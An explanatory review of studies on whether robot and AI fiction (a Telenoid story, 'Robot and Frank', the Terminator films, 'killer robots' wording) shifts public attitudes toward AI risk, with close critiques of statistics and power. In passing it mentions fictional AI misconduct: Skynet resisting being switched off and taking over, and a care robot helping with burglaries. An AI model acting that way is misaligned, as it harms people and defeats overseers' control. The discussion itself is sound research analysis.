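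### A page of science fiction and a robot on the lap

Martina Mara and Markus Appel used Telenoid, a robot developed in Japan that many people find unpleasant to look at. It is a pale android the size of a puppet, with a humanlike face and stumps for limbs, and it transmits the voice and movements of a remote operator. It is a good candidate for the uncanny valley, the roboticist Masahiro Mori's idea that as robots become more humanlike, people like them more, until a near-perfect resemblance suddenly seems eerie.

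Mara, Appel and colleagues (2013), in *Tell Me Your Story, Robot*, recruited 75 visitors aged 17 to 68 at the Ars Electronica Center, a technology museum in Linz, Austria. None had met the robot Telenoid before. Each visitor was randomly assigned to read a one-page science fiction story about the robot, a one-page factual leaflet or nothing. The visitors then held Telenoid on their laps and talked to it for five minutes. The museum employee who spoke through it asked everyone the same questions, such as how they had travelled there, and didn't know who had read what.

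Both texts described what Telenoid looks like, what it does and what it is for, such as keeping older people in touch with their families. The story added space travel, and in a passage quoted in EEJournal's *Giving a robot an origin story makes you more likely to trust*, Telenoid belongs to a species from Telvikos and travels by "Chronoportation" whenever two people on Earth want to talk across a long distance.

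Mara and Appel (2015) report in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* that people who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie than people in either of the other groups did. The readers also found it more humanlike, which the researchers believe explains the difference. The earlier paper gives averages for two other outcomes, both on seven-point scales.

| | Story | Leaflet | No text |
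|---|---|---|---|
| How useful Telenoid seemed | 5.24 | 4.50 | 3.92 |
| Willingness to get one and use it | 3.95 | 2.74 | 2.94 |

These are big differences for a page of text to make. But even the story's readers averaged slightly below the middle of the scale for willingness to buy a Telenoid. EEJournal reported that they were a third more likely to want one, but their average score was about a third higher than that of visitors who read nothing, which doesn't mean that a third more people said yes.

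The evidence is also a little weaker than the paper suggests. The three groups clearly differed overall (p = .001 for usefulness and p = .015 for willingness), and the researchers claim that the story beat both the leaflet and no text on both outcomes. They say they used the Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter when there are several comparisons. If the groups were equal in size and the correction covered all three pairs, the printed averages give p values of about .08 for story against leaflet on usefulness and .06 for story against no text on willingness, neither of which is significant at the usual .05 level. The story's lead over the leaflet on willingness is significant, at about .02. All these figures are based on 72 people, the number reported in OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015) and implied by the paper's own statistics.

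The space travel in the story may have helped because Telenoid looks less odd as an alien than as a telephone. A leaflet explaining the robot's appearance might have worked as well. The visitors also answered right after meeting the robot, so the experiment can't show whether the story still had an effect a week later.

The bigger problem with applying the experiment to AI risk is that Telenoid has no goals of its own and a human does all its talking. A visitor could stop finding it eerie and still have no reason to change their mind about whether an AI might escape control.

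### A feature film about a robot carer

Appel and colleagues used a whole film instead of a page, and questioned viewers a second time about two weeks later. They showed 29 students *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory gets a robot carer. Another 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), in which three journalists investigate a man who says he has built a time machine. Both films came out in the same summer, run for just under an hour and a half, and had the same user rating on IMDb. The students found them almost equally absorbing. The researchers excluded anyone who already knew of either film.

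The robot is never a villain, so the story has no redemption arc. Frank resents it at first, then discovers it will help him with burglaries, because planning them keeps his mind active and it has no instructions to respect the law. A viewer who worries about AI risk might notice how easily a machine with a benevolent goal becomes an accomplice. The questionnaire was about caring for the elderly and had no questions on this.

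It had three scales of seven items, each answered from one to five. The first measured how clear an idea the students had of what service robots do for older people. The second measured how well such robots fitted the students' own principles and view of themselves, which the researchers call the self-concept link. The third measured their willingness to use one, either for themselves in old age or for a relative who needed care.

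*Robot and Frank* made the biggest difference to clarity, where students who had seen the film averaged one point higher than the other group (b = 1.00). However, one item asked whether they could name several chores that a robot could do for an elderly person. They had just watched a robot do such chores, so the result mainly shows that they had paid attention to the film.

Willingness to use a robot was 0.16 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .54). After an average of 16 days, the gaps were 0.97 points for clarity and 0.12 for willingness (p = .65). The students had remembered what a care robot is for, but there was still no good evidence that they were more willing to use one.

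Schiappa's work on parasocial contact would suggest a better result. He concludes that viewers' prejudice against a group falls as they learn more new things about it, and these students apparently learned a lot about care robots. Perhaps learning about a machine works differently from learning about people. Learning that gay men are much like everyone else removes a reason to avoid them, but viewers who learn exactly how a robot would manage their day may decide they would rather manage it themselves.

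### How a film can have an indirect effect without a total effect

Appel and colleagues still concluded that the film increased acceptance of robots, because they found an indirect effect. They estimated it by multiplying the estimates for each step from the film to willingness, as Sundar and colleagues did in their survey of older adults. The film raised clarity by 1.00, each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 more on the self-concept link, and each extra point on that link went with 0.79 more willingness. The product is 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.70, and it counts as significant because the interval excludes zero. The same calculation gave 0.32 at the follow-up.

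The film could raise willingness by 0.30 through one route even though the total difference between the groups was 0.16, because the total effect is the sum of every route in the model, and some routes can be negative. The direct effect, which is whatever the film did without changing either clarity or the self-concept link, was 0.03. In the model, the remaining routes must therefore have lowered willingness by about 0.17 in total.

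The researchers suggest that understanding a new technology better can also make people dislike it. This is plausible because people are known to respond negatively to robots with advanced mental abilities, which is the starting point of *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots*, and the robot in *Robot and Frank* can hold a conversation and plan a burglary. But the estimates for the negative routes are no more reliable than the estimate for the positive one.

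Alternatively, the film might have had a small positive total effect that the study was too small to detect. An indirect effect can be easier to detect than the total effect it is part of, which statisticians call a power anomaly. People's willingness to use a robot varies for many reasons, and that variation makes a small difference between two groups hard to see. The self-concept link predicts much of the variation, so the steps that make up the indirect effect are easier to detect than the total effect.

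This convenience has a drawback, because the researchers randomly assigned only the film, not clear ideas about robots or a feeling that robots suit one's principles. Suppose an evening class teaches city-dwellers the names of tractor parts. In both the class and a comparison group, the people who know most about tractors tend to have grown up on farms, and they are also more likely to own a tractor. The class raises knowledge and knowledge goes with ownership, so multiplying the two estimates gives a positive indirect effect of the class on owning tractors, even though nobody bought a tractor because of the class.

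Something similar could have happened here. A student who looked after her grandmother might know what a care robot could do and also be keen to have one, whichever film she saw. The follow-up doesn't rule this out, because the same students, with the same backgrounds, answered the second questionnaire. The last link is also suspiciously strong. One item on the self-concept scale asks whether people are reluctant to imagine robots supporting the elderly, and one on the willingness scale asks whether they could imagine using such a robot in old age. Anyone who agrees with one will probably disagree with the other, so the link may largely come from measuring the same opinion twice.

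The indirect effect is therefore weak evidence that *Robot and Frank* persuaded anyone. It describes one way the film might have persuaded students, if it did. The randomised comparison estimates the total effect, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.34 to 0.66, so the film could have made students noticeably more willing to use a robot, or somewhat less willing.

### How small an effect these experiments could find

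The width of that interval is mostly due to the number of students. Researchers usually plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the .05 level. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the .05 level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The true difference between the groups, d, is measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people's answers vary. Men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres, so a d of 0.75 would be a difference of about 5 centimetres in average height between two groups of men, and a d of 0.2 would be about 1.4 centimetres.

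The study of *Robot and Frank* had about 28 people in each group, so the smallest difference it could reliably detect was d = √(15.7 ÷ 28) = 0.75. Detecting a difference of d = 0.2 just as reliably would take 15.7 ÷ 0.04, or about 390 people in each group. The middle column below converts the differences into points on the five-point willingness scale, using a standard deviation of 0.93, which follows from the standard error that Appel and colleagues report.

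| True difference (standard deviations) | In points of willingness | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 63 |
| 0.35 | 0.33 | 128 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 392 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1,570 |

If watching the film shifted willingness by 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the effect about eight times in nine. Even the effect of a typical story would be hard to detect. Braddock and Dillard's average effect on beliefs, r = .17, corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when half the people see the story, and detecting that would take nearly 130 people in each group.

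Appel and colleagues instead aimed for at least 25 people in each group, because other methodologists had recommended a minimum of 20 to guard against false positives. That rule doesn't help much with the opposite error of missing a real effect. They admit that the sample was rather small, probably because each student had to give up about two hours and then answer an email two weeks later.

Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they do find, so the direction of the Telenoid result is more believable than its size. With about 24 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The difference between the story and the leaflet, in the story's favor, was about 0.65 for usefulness and 0.8 for willingness. A true difference of 0.3 would usually have been non-significant, and would have reached significance only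 when chance made it look much larger.

### Friendly and hostile portrayals

Stein and Banks came closer to the question of redeemed machines by comparing positive and negative portrayals of humanoid robots. They treated both as parasocial contact. Cultivation research mainly looks at how much people watch, but Stein and Banks wanted a theory that also covered how the encounters go. That matters for the Terminator because the second film brings back the same robot but changes how it treats people.

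The portrayals slightly changed participants' mental models and the social distance they wanted from humanoid robots, but many of their beliefs and attitudes did not change. Social distance is how close a relationship a person would accept with a member of some group. For example, someone might accept robots in the same city but not next door or in the family.

Stein and Banks call these changes small but meaningful. The changes are at least in line with the small effects that stories generally have, and they offer some support for the idea that a friendly robot on screen can make people want less distance from real ones. But wanting to keep humanoid robots at a distance is poor evidence that a person believes in AI risk, since someone might object to having one next door only because it would be noisy.

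A comparison between friendly and hostile robots also can't show how people respond to a character who is both. The two effects might cancel out, or viewers might go by whichever side they saw last. Appel and colleagues expect any neutral or positive depiction of a technology to make people more accepting of it, but suspect that stories about dangerous inventions and human hubris would do this less well. Their theory doesn't settle how viewers would respond to *Terminator 2*, which has both a lovable robot and a catastrophic invention.

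Their emphasis on clarity creates a further difficulty, because a frightening film can also give people a very clear idea of a technology. Someone who had never thought about military AI would leave *Terminator 2* with a detailed idea of what it might do, how it might react to being switched off, and what would follow, but this is unlikely to make them want the technology.

### Real robots and the fear of losing control

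The experiment that came closest to measuring attitudes to AI risk used no fiction. In *I saw it on YouTube!*, Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) showed each of 160 people online one of five short videos. Four featured Boston Dynamics robots, either the doglike Spot or the humanlike Atlas. Each robot appeared in one video that showed off its abilities and another where a human mistreated it, for example by hitting it with a hockey stick. The fifth video showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner.

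Everyone then rated five hopes and four concerns about AI on seven-point scales. The concerns were that AI would take people's jobs, kill people in warfare, lack ethical reasoning and escape human control. People who had watched Boston Dynamics robots were more hopeful than people who had watched the Roomba vacuum cleaner, with average hope ratings of 5.49 for Spot, 5.31 for Atlas and 4.85 for the Roomba. They were also more uncomfortable with robots, particularly after seeing Spot. A study that measured only hope or only discomfort would have missed one of these effects.

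The combined scale of concerns showed no significant difference (p = .127). The F statistic reported with it would give p = .04, but the reported effect size agrees with .127, so the F is probably a misprint. On individual concerns, people who had seen the advanced robots worried significantly more about jobs (p = .005). Their concern was also higher about losing control of AI (p = .053) and about AI killing people in warfare (p = .057), but these differences were just short of significance.

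The result on losing control is suggestive at best. It was one of nine statements, so it would need a p value below about .006 to pass a standard correction for multiple tests. But the study also had little chance of finding a modest effect. Küster and colleagues' power calculation, which called for 172 people, was for detecting the effects of mistreatment on how people saw Spot and Atlas. Only about 31 people seem to have watched the Roomba. Comparing them with the other 129 would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations or more, and the observed difference on losing control was about 0.4.

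People who watched the videos thought that the mistreated Atlas deserved more compassion and protection than the unharmed one. The paper doesn't show whether this sympathy also affected their fear of losing control of AI, because Küster and colleagues combined viewers of mistreated and unharmed robots for the questions about AI. If both groups had been equally afraid, that would have been direct evidence that sympathy for a machine can change without fear changing too.

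These machines were also real, and people may judge real machines differently from fictional characters, so their reactions to a video of Atlas may not match their reactions to a film about the T-800.

### Fiction about AI since 2024

No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have shown people a film clip, game or story about AI and then measured whether they expected AI to escape human control. No such experiment from any year seems to have used a story in which a dangerous machine reforms. An experiment on autonomous weapons addressed a question closer to policy, but it varied the wording of a survey rather than showing people a story.

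The gap is surprising, because a basic experiment would be fairly cheap. Filmmakers rarely shoot the same film with both a reformed and an unreformed villain, but a short written story can easily have two endings, and the Telenoid experiment used just one page. Three groups of 390 people, including one that reads about something other than machines, would total 1,170 participants. Küster and colleagues paid participants £1 each for about six minutes. Even at £5 each, to cover a longer story and a second questionnaire, the payments would total less than £6,000.

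Those numbers might still be too small. The two versions would share most of the story, including the frightening part, so changing the ending should make less difference than reading a story at all. If the true difference were only 0.1 standard deviations, each group would need about 1,570 people. A non-significant result from a smaller study would not show whether the ending has a small effect or none.

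Participants today would also have more experience of AI than the visitors who met Telenoid or the students who watched *Robot and Frank*, because many have used chatbots. Banks (2026) argues in *Ghosting the Machine* that researchers should stop calling people's relations with chatbots parasocial, because the term describes one-sided relations with characters, who can't respond. If she is right, findings about film robots may not carry over to chatbots, and in a new experiment researchers would need to ask participants how often they use them. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may care much less how a story about AI ends than someone who has never tried one.

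## Surveys of film viewing and beliefs about AI

Researchers have asked about AI escaping human control in few experiments on robot stories, but they have done so in some surveys. In two American surveys from spring 2020, researchers asked the same people about AI and science fiction. Like the recall surveys, both predate ChatGPT.

### Skynet in the focus group

Nader and colleagues started with focus groups at the University of Texas at Austin, offering film students, computer science students and university staff free pizza for taking part. They asked some general questions about AI, showed clips from *Terminator 2* with a description of Skynet, and then asked whether it was reasonable to worry about an AI apocalypse.

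Only one participant called doomsday scenarios like those in *The Terminator* realistic, and even that person expected a different kind of disaster. They thought people were more likely to build an AI that was "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way", which would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product.

The groups talked more about bias, privacy and surveillance than about doomsday, even with Skynet fresh in their minds. This suggests that a few clips don't easily lead educated adults to predict an apocalypse. But the students may not have wanted to look gullible in front of their classmates. Nader and colleagues also used the groups mainly to decide what to ask in their survey.

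The researchers used *Terminator 2* only as an example of dangerous AI. To prompt discussion of good AI, they showed the groups pictures of WALL-E and R2-D2. The paper also describes male AI companions as typically aggressive and gives the Terminator films as an example. This is an odd description of the machine in *Terminator 2*, because a boy teaches it not to kill.

### What Americans thought of the Terminator films

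The survey had 1,222 respondents, with quotas to match the US population on age, education and gender. Respondents rated the portrayal of AI in 15 films, series and games. For the Terminator franchise, 34.7% called the portrayal negative, 16.1% called it positive and 39.8% called it a mix of both. The franchise had the highest negative share and the lowest positive share of the 15 titles.

The many mixed answers for the Terminator franchise don't show that the T-800's change of sides influenced respondents. "A mix of both" was the most common answer for every title except *WALL-E*, and only two titles had a smaller share of mixed answers than Terminator. *I, Robot* is a better comparison because it also has a friendly robot and a hostile central computer, and only 20.1% called its portrayal negative. The heroic T-800 in some of the films apparently hasn't improved the franchise's reputation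 much, although respondents were judging the whole series and may have had the first film in mind.

About half of respondents (48.5%) thought the Terminator franchise's portrayal of AI was unrealistic, and 35.1% thought it was realistic. When asked separately what they thought AI could do, 228 respondents (19%) ticked "take over the world" and 624 ticked "replace human jobs".

### Entertainment as a source of information

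Nader and colleagues found no significant link between getting information about AI from entertainment and expecting an AI takeover. If films teach people to expect a takeover, that belief should be more common among those who get their information from entertainment. In the survey, 560 people named entertainment as a source and 572 named the news, and many named both.

People who named entertainment as a source were more likely to think that AI could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who named the news. The odds of ticking "replace human jobs" were 1.39 times as high among people who named entertainment as among those who didn't, and 1.45 times as high for the news. People who take an interest in AI probably name more sources and tick more of the things it can do.

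The result on takeover is evidence against a large effect of films, but films could still have a small one, because a comparison of 560 people with the other 662 would reliably detect only gaps of about six percentage points or more. People may also not know where their ideas come from. Someone who saw *The Terminator* at fourteen and now reads a newspaper will probably name the newspaper as the source of their ideas.

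### Realism and the belief in a takeover

Nader and colleagues also asked whether entertainment media represents AI realistically. They report that people who said yes were 1.3 times as likely to believe that AI could take over the world (p = .005). The counts in the paper don't support this result, which would otherwise be the survey's most direct evidence that fiction shapes beliefs about AI risk.

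The table gives percentages calculated from those counts. It leaves out people who neither agreed nor disagreed that the media is realistic, and the last two rows also leave out people who were neutral about the belief in question.

| Belief | Think entertainment shows AI realistically | Think it doesn't | Odds ratio in the paper | p in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take over the world | 24% (108 of 455) | 19% (33 of 175) | 1.3 | .005 |
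| AI could replace human jobs | 54% (247 of 455) | 69% (120 of 175) | 0.5 | below .001 |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% (207 of 455) | 59% (104 of 175) | 0.6 | .003 |
| Optimistic about the future of AI | 83% (300 of 362) | 64% (77 of 121) | 2.8 | below .001 |
| Could have affection for an AI | 42% (153 of 361) | 15% (23 of 149) | 4.0 | below .001 |

An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, where the odds are the number of people who hold a belief divided by the number who don't. For takeover, the odds are 108 ÷ 347 = 0.31 in one group and 33 ÷ 142 = 0.23 in the other, so the odds ratio is 1.34. Odds ratios can exaggerate differences when a belief is common. For affection, the odds ratio is 4.0, but the share of people who hold the belief is only about 2.8 times as large in one group (42%) as in the other (15%).

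A chi-square test measures how far such counts are from those expected if the two answers were unrelated. For the takeover row, our recalculation gives a chi-square of 1.73 (p = .19), which is not significant. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 points lower to about 12 points higher among people who think entertainment is realistic. The other four rows remain significant on the same test.

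The researchers may have included the neutral group in their test. At most 592 people were neutral about the media's realism, and 87 of them (15%) thought AI could take over the world. With all three groups, the chi-square is about 13.9 and p is about .001 rather than .005, though p could be .005 if a few dozen people skipped the question about realism. However, according to the paper's methods section, the researchers didn't run chi-square tests on tick-all-that-apply questions, and the takeover item is part of one.

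Including the neutral group would make the result significant, because neutral respondents ticked fewer boxes of every kind. By the same arithmetic, about 43% of them thought AI could replace jobs and 37% thought it could run surveillance, less than in either of the other groups. They probably had few opinions about AI or were hurrying through the questionnaire, so their low figure for takeover is weak evidence about the influence of films.

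Nader and colleagues suggest that people who find screen AI realistic pick up fiction's themes of robot apocalypse and romance, while jobs and surveillance are themes of the news. Without the takeover result, only the finding about affection supports the claim about fiction. The clearer pattern is that people who found screen AI realistic were generally more at ease with AI. They were more optimistic about its future and less worried about jobs and surveillance.

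Even this pattern may have little to do with films. Elsewhere in the survey, younger people, men and people with more education were more optimistic about AI, and more of them could imagine an emotional relationship with an AI. Older people, women and people with less education were more likely to think that AI could replace jobs. If younger people also find screen AI more realistic, age alone could produce much of the pattern in the table, and the tests didn't adjust for age. The word "realistic" is also vague, because a respondent could have been thinking of Skynet or of the charming operating system in *Her*, which 54.2% rated as realistic.

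### Science fiction viewing and support for AI

Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Questioning the same people twice makes it easier to separate the influence of viewing from opinions they already held. Participants said how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology. They also said whether they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money and banning AI altogether. The answers about AI gave a support score from 0 to 4.

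Science fiction viewing predicted neither support in the first interview (b = .04) nor change in support by the second (b = .02). Each b is the difference in support associated with one step on the viewing scale, which runs in three steps from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. All else being equal, the most frequent viewers therefore ended up about 0.06 points more supportive than the least frequent. The 95% interval for that gap, based on the standard error, is roughly −0.1 to 0.2 points. So the study rules out a large average effect in either direction on support over those months.

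At the start of the survey, participants wrote down the first thing that came to mind when they thought about artificial intelligence. Brewer and colleagues counted 260 answers (13%) that presented AI as a Pandora's box. These people wrote about AI taking over, spying or destroying jobs, or simply called it scary. Frequent viewers of science fiction were slightly less likely than other people to give such answers, though the difference wasn't significant. This fits poorly with cultivation theory, which would predict that frequent viewers are more likely to give them.

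Science fiction came up in 203 answers (11%). The most common reference was to the Terminator or Skynet, which 35 people mentioned (under 2% of the sample), more than twice as many as mentioned *I, Robot* or its star, Will Smith. People who mentioned science fiction were no less supportive of AI than anyone else, so a film can apparently be the first thing someone associates with AI without making them oppose it. By contrast, people who gave a Pandora's box answer were 0.26 points less supportive.

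### When viewing did make a difference

Opposite effects in different groups could cancel out in the averages, so Brewer and colleagues also tested whether the effect of viewing depended on news and conversation. Among people who rarely followed technology news, the most and least frequent viewers of science fiction had almost the same predicted support (2.40 and 2.33). Among people who followed it nearly every day, predicted support was much higher for the most frequent viewers (2.89) than for the least frequent (2.30).

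Discussing technology showed the opposite pattern. Among frequent viewers, the predicted score was 2.65 for those who rarely discussed technology and 1.77 for those who discussed it nearly every day. The researchers suggest that favourable news coverage helps viewers dismiss the menacing machines, and that people talk more about those machines than about the harmless ones.

Both explanations are plausible, but the predictions describe people at the extremes of the scales. Someone who talks about technology every day is likely to read about it too, and then the effects largely cancel out. The published coefficients imply that a person who watches, reads and talks nearly every day would be only about 0.1 points more supportive than a person who does none of these. Adding all the combinations to the model raised the share of the variation in support that it explained from 48.5% to 49.3%.

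Science fiction seems to matter more for technologies that people hear little about from other sources. An online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 covered mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (making another planet habitable), neither of which is possible yet. On support scales from 0 to 4, each step up the viewing scale went with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming. The most frequent viewers supported mind uploading by nearly a full point more than the least frequent. This is surprising, because *Black Mirror* shows uploaded minds being imprisoned and tortured.

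Frequent viewers were also slightly more likely to think that people would develop terraforming, but not clearly more likely to think that they would develop mind uploading. People who felt more absorbed in science fiction thought both technologies more likely. Anyone who rarely watched automatically scored zero for absorption, so that score partly measures viewing as well. As in the recall surveys, enthusiasm for technology could explain both the viewing and the support.

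If viewing does have an effect, a frightening story may still increase interest in a technology by making it seem possible. A viewer could leave *Terminator 2* more convinced that people will build very powerful AI, and perhaps more eager to see it. They might then also worry more about a machine like Skynet, because they would think it more likely to exist. The survey didn't cover AI, so this is speculation.

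### Easier to imagine than to believe

Interviews can show how people use films when they think about the future, which rating scales mostly miss. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students at universities in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25. They excluded students of science, engineering and mathematics, and anyone who worked in IT. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student actually expected to happen.

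Fifty of the 60 students interviewed brought up science fiction without being prompted. For many, *Terminator* was the first image of a bad future, and about a third used films as shorthand, naming one and assuming the interviewer would understand the reference. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Only eight denied that science fiction had influenced them, and seven of them referred to it anyway.

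Students found good futures much harder to describe. They mentioned cures for diseases and machines that did the housework, and one compared the future to a robot vacuum cleaner. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap. They found only a few references to positive science fiction, which were to *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. The T-800 protecting a boy was not among them, although *Terminator* was one of the films that students mentioned most readily. This fits the prediction that audiences remember the danger however the story ends, but many of these students had probably never seen the second film.

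Most of the students saw some truth in science fiction but thought it greatly exaggerated. Only two thought it highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. They tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so relentlessly negative. Vicsek and Pinter also point out that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like the plot of a film. If they are right, *Terminator 2* could make some people less worried about AI risk for a reason unrelated to its redemption arc.

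A simpler explanation for part of the imagination gap is that disasters may be easier to describe than happiness, with or without Hollywood. Dante's *Inferno*, for example, has always had more readers than his *Paradiso*. The interviews didn't include a group that had never absorbed any science fiction, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from films. They also can't provide an effect size, and 60 students in one city don't represent the public.

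The students of 2024–25 relied less on films than those of 2021–22, because many had used ChatGPT or similar tools. They talked more about misinformation and jobs. Using the tools led some to think the films were exaggerated, while others wondered what would come next if a chatbot could already converse so well. A film's effect on beliefs about AI may therefore depend on the year researchers measure it.

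### How many people expect a catastrophe

The share of people who seem to believe in AI risk depends heavily on the question asked. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. Nearly half agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The public appeared far less worried in the two surveys from 2020.

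| Survey | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brewer and colleagues, March 2020 | Wrote down the first thing that came to mind about AI | 3% mentioned the end of the world or a takeover |
| Nader and colleagues, spring 2020 | Ticked the things AI can do | 19% ticked "take over the world" |
| Anthis and colleagues, mid-2023 | Agreed or disagreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction | 47.9% agreed |

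Worry probably grew over those three years, which included the launch of ChatGPT, but much of the difference must come from how the questions were asked. People answering without prompts name what is already on their minds. They can tick a danger in a list if it merely seems possible, and some agree with a printed statement about something they had never considered. In the 2023 survey, 57.2% also agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some people seem to have agreed with both statements.

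Questions that keep the same wording give a better idea of the trend. Anthis and colleagues found that the share of Americans who thought AI might harm future generations rose from 69.2% in late 2021 to 74.7% in spring 2023. In mid-2023, 72.4% called AI safety one of the most important issues in the world. Opinion may have moved a good deal since then.

Some polls ask about fiction. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019 and found that 40% had learned about AI from films or television shows, compared with 42% from television news and commentary and 13% from products that use AI. They also cite a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Anthis and colleagues asked how often people read or watched media related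 to AI, but that could mean either a news report on ChatGPT or a *Terminator* film.

When Kelley and colleagues asked people what feelings AI brought to mind, they classified any mention of Skynet or the Terminator as "futuristic", a category they treated as neither positive nor negative. But an Australian who saw AI as possibly "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)" clearly meant the hostile machine rather than the one that saves John Connor.

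The same survey suggests that familiar films can't be the main cause of worry about AI. Worry appeared in 33% of answers in Canada and 30% in the United States, but in only 14% in South Korea and 9% in India. Hollywood sells its robot films in all four countries, though not necessarily to the same share of the population. The Indian figure may be too low, because Indian survey panels have a reputation for giving answers they think will please. South Koreans often mentioned home automation and voice assistants, so everyday use of the technology may explain their lower rate of worry better than films do.

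## The "killer robots" survey experiment

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision, so they resemble the T-800 in *The Terminator* (1984) more closely than any other real technology. Since 2013 an alliance of pressure groups, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has sought a treaty to ban them. Its opponents say the phrase "killer robots" exploits fear created by films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this on 1,000 Americans in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), published in International Studies Quarterly. They measured opposition to the weapons, which differs from belief in AI risk because someone can oppose a weapon that might shoot the wrong person without expecting it to escape human control.

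### The argument over the name

When the campaign began, Gregory McNeal complained in Forbes that Human Rights Watch, one of the campaign's main members, was relying on "scare tactics". Carpenter quotes him on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian security institute, wonders whether people would fear these weapons at all if James Cameron hadn't made the Terminator films.

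Carpenter's conversations with campaigners suggested that they had chosen the name mainly to interest journalists, and it seems to have worked. According to Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor*, after the first United Nations meeting of experts on the weapons, in May 2014, the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" above a picture from *RoboCop*. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter says that journalists and bloggers, rather than the campaign groups, were responsible for most of the references to science fiction.

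The source of the public's fear matters partly because the laws of war include a clause that invokes the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a weapon. The openDemocracy article *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* describes how Human Rights Watch uses this clause to argue for a ban. If films had caused the public's opposition, a government could reply that the opposition had little to do with conscience.

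But experts may also find it convenient to blame films. Pintér describes research by Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers and concluded in 2010 that science fiction gives them an alibi, because they can attribute the public's fears to films and avoid discussing them. A fear that began with a film may still be correct.

### The wording and the order of the questions

The polling company YouGov ran the survey in 2013, with a sample matched to the American population on age, race, education, military status and other characteristics. In Duck of Minerva's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), Carpenter reports that 55% opposed the weapons, including nearly 40% of the sample who opposed them strongly, while 26% were in favour and 18% were unsure. In response to a second question, 53% supported the campaign for a ban.

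In the first question, 500 people read dry military language and the other 500 read about "lethal robots". In the second, half read about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and half about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The answers barely differed. Everyone was also asked which popular science fiction films and series they had seen from a list. Half answered this before the weapons questions and half afterwards, so that only the first group had just been reminded of the films. Young and Carpenter summarise the results on the political science site Good Authority, and Pintér adds the comparison of franchises in the last row below.

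| Comparison | Randomly assigned? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Killer robots" or military wording | Yes | No significant difference |
| Film questions first or last | Yes | No significant difference |
| Much or little science fiction seen | No | The most devoted viewers were more opposed |
| Film questions first or last, among the most devoted viewers | The order was, the viewing wasn't | More opposed when films came first |
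| Frightening or hopeful franchises seen | No | Viewers of the frightening ones were more likely to be opposed |

The first two results rule out a large effect, though not a small one. With 500 people in each group and about 55% opposed, the survey could reliably detect only a gap of about nine percentage points or more. If the phrase "killer robots" added five points to the opposition, a survey of this size would fail to detect it nearly two times in three. Even so, the campaign's name probably did not create the majority against these weapons, because people who read the military wording were about as opposed.

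The name may have made so little difference because the questions were already alarming. The word "killer" adds little for someone who has just read that a machine will decide whom to kill. The phrase could also have frightened some respondents and amused others, which would leave the average almost unchanged. A reader of Carpenter's post objected that it sounds like something from a comic and makes a serious issue easier to belittle. Carpenter replied that she had considered both possibilities.

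Researchers had reason to test the wording, because *How to Engage the Public* (2015), a paper on surveys about armed robots, warns that emotional wording and language that makes robots seem human can bias answers. "Lethal robots" does a little of both, since it presents the machine as a soldier rather than equipment. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, asked 2,000 people a milder question, whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed, and the term they read didn't significantly change their answers either (p = .36).

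### Why a list of films is weaker than a film

Ticking titles on a checklist takes a minute or two. Nobody becomes absorbed in the list, grows fond of a character on it or learns anything new about machines from it. The list included hopeful titles as well as killer robots, so the reminder wasn't purely frightening.

A more basic limitation is that the order of the questions affects only what people have in mind when they answer. Both halves of the sample had grown up in a country where almost everyone knows the Terminator. If the films had made all 1,000 people more afraid of armed robots in the 1990s, both halves would have been equally afraid, and asking about films first would have made no difference. Young and Carpenter therefore tested priming, not cultivation. Some people who weren't asked about films first probably thought of the Terminator anyway.

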